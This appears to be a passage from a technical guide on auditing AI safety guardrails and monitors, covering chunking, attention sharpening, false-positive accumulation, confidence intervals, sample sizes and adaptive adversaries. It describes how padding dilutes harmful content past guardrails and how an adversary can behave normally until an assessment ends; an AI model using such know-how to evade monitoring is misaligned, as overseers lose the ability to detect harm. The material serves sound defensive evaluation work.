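Attention sharpening makes selected heads concentrate more on the tokens they already favour. If a head gives each of 100 harmful tokens 20 times as much weight as each of 10,000 filler tokens, the harmful passage gets 2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000), or 17%, of the head's attention. Dividing the head's raw attention scores by a temperature of 0.5 squares the ratio from 20 to 400, which raises the passage's share to 80%. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals, whereas chunking works with any guardrail.

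They chose the settings for each length, separately for prompts and responses, on 70% of the items and tested them on the rest. Both remedies kept the guardrail's original verdict if it was already "unsafe". F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are really harmful. These are averages for six guardrails:

| Test set and measure | Unchanged (%) | Chunked (%) | Sharpened (%) |
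|---|---|---|---|
| Padded benchmark items, F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Padded benchmark items, false positives | 16.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Long responses, first set, F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long responses, first set, false positives | 26.3 | 31.5 | 20.4 |
| Long responses, second set, F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Long responses, second set, false positives | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.8 |
| Long attacks, first set, recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
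| Long attacks, second set, recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |

The gains in F1 look better than they would be in use, because 58% of the padded benchmark items are harmful. On that mix, a guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 of 73%, well above the scores of the unchanged guardrails. Harmful inputs are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so the rise in false positives from 16.9% to 29.4% would matter far more there. The two attack sets contain no harmless inputs, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from flagging more inputs of every kind.

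Sharpening reduced false positives on both sets of long responses, even though it never overturns an "unsafe" verdict. It probably did so by producing a readable "safe" verdict where the first output had been unparseable.

Chunking helped some guardrails much more than others. Averaged over the five test sets, the main measure rose by 40 points for each of the two NemotronGuard models and 1.8 for Qwen3Guard, but did not rise for PolyGuard. Chunking also made the guardrails process 1.4 times the original number of tokens at the shortest length and 2.9 times at the longest. Sharpening made them process 1.5 to 1.8 times the original number.

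Using one fixed chunk size for each guardrail raised the average over the five test sets from 61.8% to 82.2%. The full selection procedure, which chooses settings by length, raised it only slightly more, to 83.6%. On 256-word inputs, however, the unchanged guardrails had a slightly higher F1 than any version with a fixed chunk size, so short inputs are better left whole.

### The false-positive cost of chunking

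Flagging an input when any chunk looks unsafe is a maximum over chunks, so false alarms accumulate. With 16 independent chunks and a false-positive rate of 0.5% per chunk, the rate for the whole input is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^16 = 7.7%.

To keep the whole input at 1%, each chunk can have a rate of only

1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/16) = 0.063%.

A false-alarm rate of 0.0625% per chunk guarantees a rate of at most 1% across 16 chunks, because 16 × 0.0625% is 1%. The overall rate is usually lower because false alarms in real inputs tend to cluster.

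The stricter threshold lowers recall. Suppose the scores of benign and harmful chunks are normally distributed with the same spread, and the harmful mean is 3.5 standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags 0.5% of benign chunks catches 82% of harmful ones. One that flags 0.063% catches 61%.

Chen and colleagues' measurements show the accumulation clearly. These are average false-positive rates for the six guardrails with a fixed chunk size, with the number of chunks in brackets:

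| Input length (words) | 64-word chunks (%) | 128-word chunks (%) | 256-word chunks (%) | 512-word chunks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8 (4) | 17.8 (2) | 14.2 (1) | 14.2 (1) |
| 4,096 | 44.3 (64) | 35.2 (32) | 27.8 (16) | 22.2 (8) |
| 32,768 | 75.5 (512) | 57.7 (256) | 45.4 (128) | 34.9 (64) |

Most chunks of a long input contain only filler. In the last column, the rise from 14.2% to 34.9% over 63 additional chunks implies a false-positive rate of about 0.4% per chunk, if errors are independent. That is close to the 0.5% in the worked example, even though the researchers had screened the filler with guardrails. The rate would probably be higher on unscreened text.

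Larger chunks give fewer chances for a false alarm but dilute the harmful passage more. At the longest length, 256-word chunks gave the highest average F1, 78.1% compared with 40.2% for the unchanged guardrails. An operator who weights false positives more heavily than F1 does would probably choose larger chunks or a stricter threshold.

The simplest way to set that threshold is to take the highest chunk score in each benign session and calibrate on those maxima, much as Alfano and colleagues did with their probe. This accounts for any dependence between chunks. But it requires a numerical score, so a guardrail that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can't be adjusted this way.

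Scoring in chunks, like using a short scoring window, can miss harm that is spread out. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety in long agent sessions, reports that most misses were cases where the risk lay in the connection between several steps. The audit should include harmful items of this kind and report recall on them separately.

### Comparing each item with its unpadded version

The natural control for each padded item is the same item without padding. Suppose a monitor catches 270 of 300 harmful items without padding and 240 with it. If 36 verdicts changed from caught to missed and 6 changed the other way, the 10-percentage-point fall in the catch rate has a 95% interval of about ±4.1 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would give ±5.7 points, because it ignores how hard each item is.

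Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis for comparing two language models on the same questions. The number of verdicts that changed in each direction is also informative. If 20 changed each way, recall would be the same with and without padding, but the monitor would clearly be reacting to the filler.

Some verdicts may change even without padding, since language models can give different outputs on repeated runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. The equivalent in a padding audit is to score every unpadded item twice. If 2% of verdicts change between those runs, a 2% change after padding is not evidence of a padding effect.

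Related items also provide less information than the same number of independent items. Ten rewordings of one request may all succeed or fail together, and so may ten padded versions of one item. In Miller's example from a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. An auditor who combines cells or uses rewordings can compute intervals by resampling whole base items, with all their versions, instead of individual scores. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both paired and grouped data.

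### How many sessions an audit needs

If a monitor flags none of n independent benign sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be above zero. The largest rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives roughly p = 3/n. No flags in 300 benign sessions therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact minimum as 299 trials for a rate of 1%. For 0.1%, the same formula requires 2,995.

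The calculation also works for missed attacks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies it to the actions of AI agents and finds that after ten clean trials, a failure rate as high as 25.9% is still plausible. Lowering that upper bound to 0.5% takes 598 clean trials, and at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 actions still have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. A monitor's operator should likewise convert the error rate per session into the expected number of errors per day. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 10,000 benign sessions would produce about 100 false alarms.

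Cells with a few errors need intervals too. The usual interval, based on the normal distribution, has zero width when a monitor gets every item right or every item wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that it is also too narrow in small samples, and recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for recall runs from 79% to 96% when a monitor catches 45 of 50 harmful items, and from 86% to 93% when it catches 270 of 300.

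### A pass criterion for the worst cell

The criterion should apply to every cell of the grid, because an average can hide a length or position at which the monitor fails, and an attacker needs only one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, fixes the acceptable failure rate in advance and certifies a system only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is no higher. Under the same rule, a monitor passes only if, in every cell, the lower bound on recall reaches a declared floor and the upper bound on the false-positive rate stays below a declared ceiling.

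Eight lengths and five positions give 40 cells. If each cell uses a one-sided 95% bound, a monitor whose true recall is below the floor in at least one cell has at most a 5% chance of passing. Having many cells doesn't raise that limit, but it does make a good monitor more likely to fail.

Suppose the recall floor is 80% and the monitor's true recall is 90% in every cell. With 50 items per cell, the monitor must catch at least 45 to pass. It has about a 62% chance of doing so in any given cell, so it will almost certainly fail at least one of the 40 cells. With 300 items per cell, it must catch at least 252, and its chance of failing any of the 40 cells falls to about 2%.

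Checking the false-positive rate requires even larger samples. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of flagging none of 300 benign sessions, and a single flag would push the upper bound above 1%. With about 5,000 sessions, the same monitor would pass a 1% ceiling in a given cell more than 99% of the time. Benign sessions are easier to collect than attacks, and they need fewer position cells because they contain no harmful passage to locate.

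### An adversary who adapts

A fixed grid measures performance only on the combinations it contains. Someone who can query the monitor may search for inputs outside the grid, which the intervals don't cover. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against them. Its own tests use an adversary who knows which defence they face. An auditor can similarly give a separate team access to the monitor and a fixed number of queries, then report the team's success rate alongside the grid results.

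Such a test is stronger, but it still ends. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary who behaves normally until the assessment is over. Suppose the assessor passes an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ and then leaves H sessions unexamined. If interference raises the rate of harmful events from p to v, the expected number of additional events can be at least

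H · (v − p) · (1 − γ).

With 1,000 unexamined sessions, a rise from 1% to 5%, and a 95% chance of passing, the expected increase is 38 events. A larger grid or a stricter threshold changes this number only if it changes one of these terms.

In one experiment, Singh tested continued checking against an adversary that could see the monitoring rule and its running score. The system permanently lost its authorisation if the score went too high. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, partly because the system carried out fewer tasks after losing authorisation.
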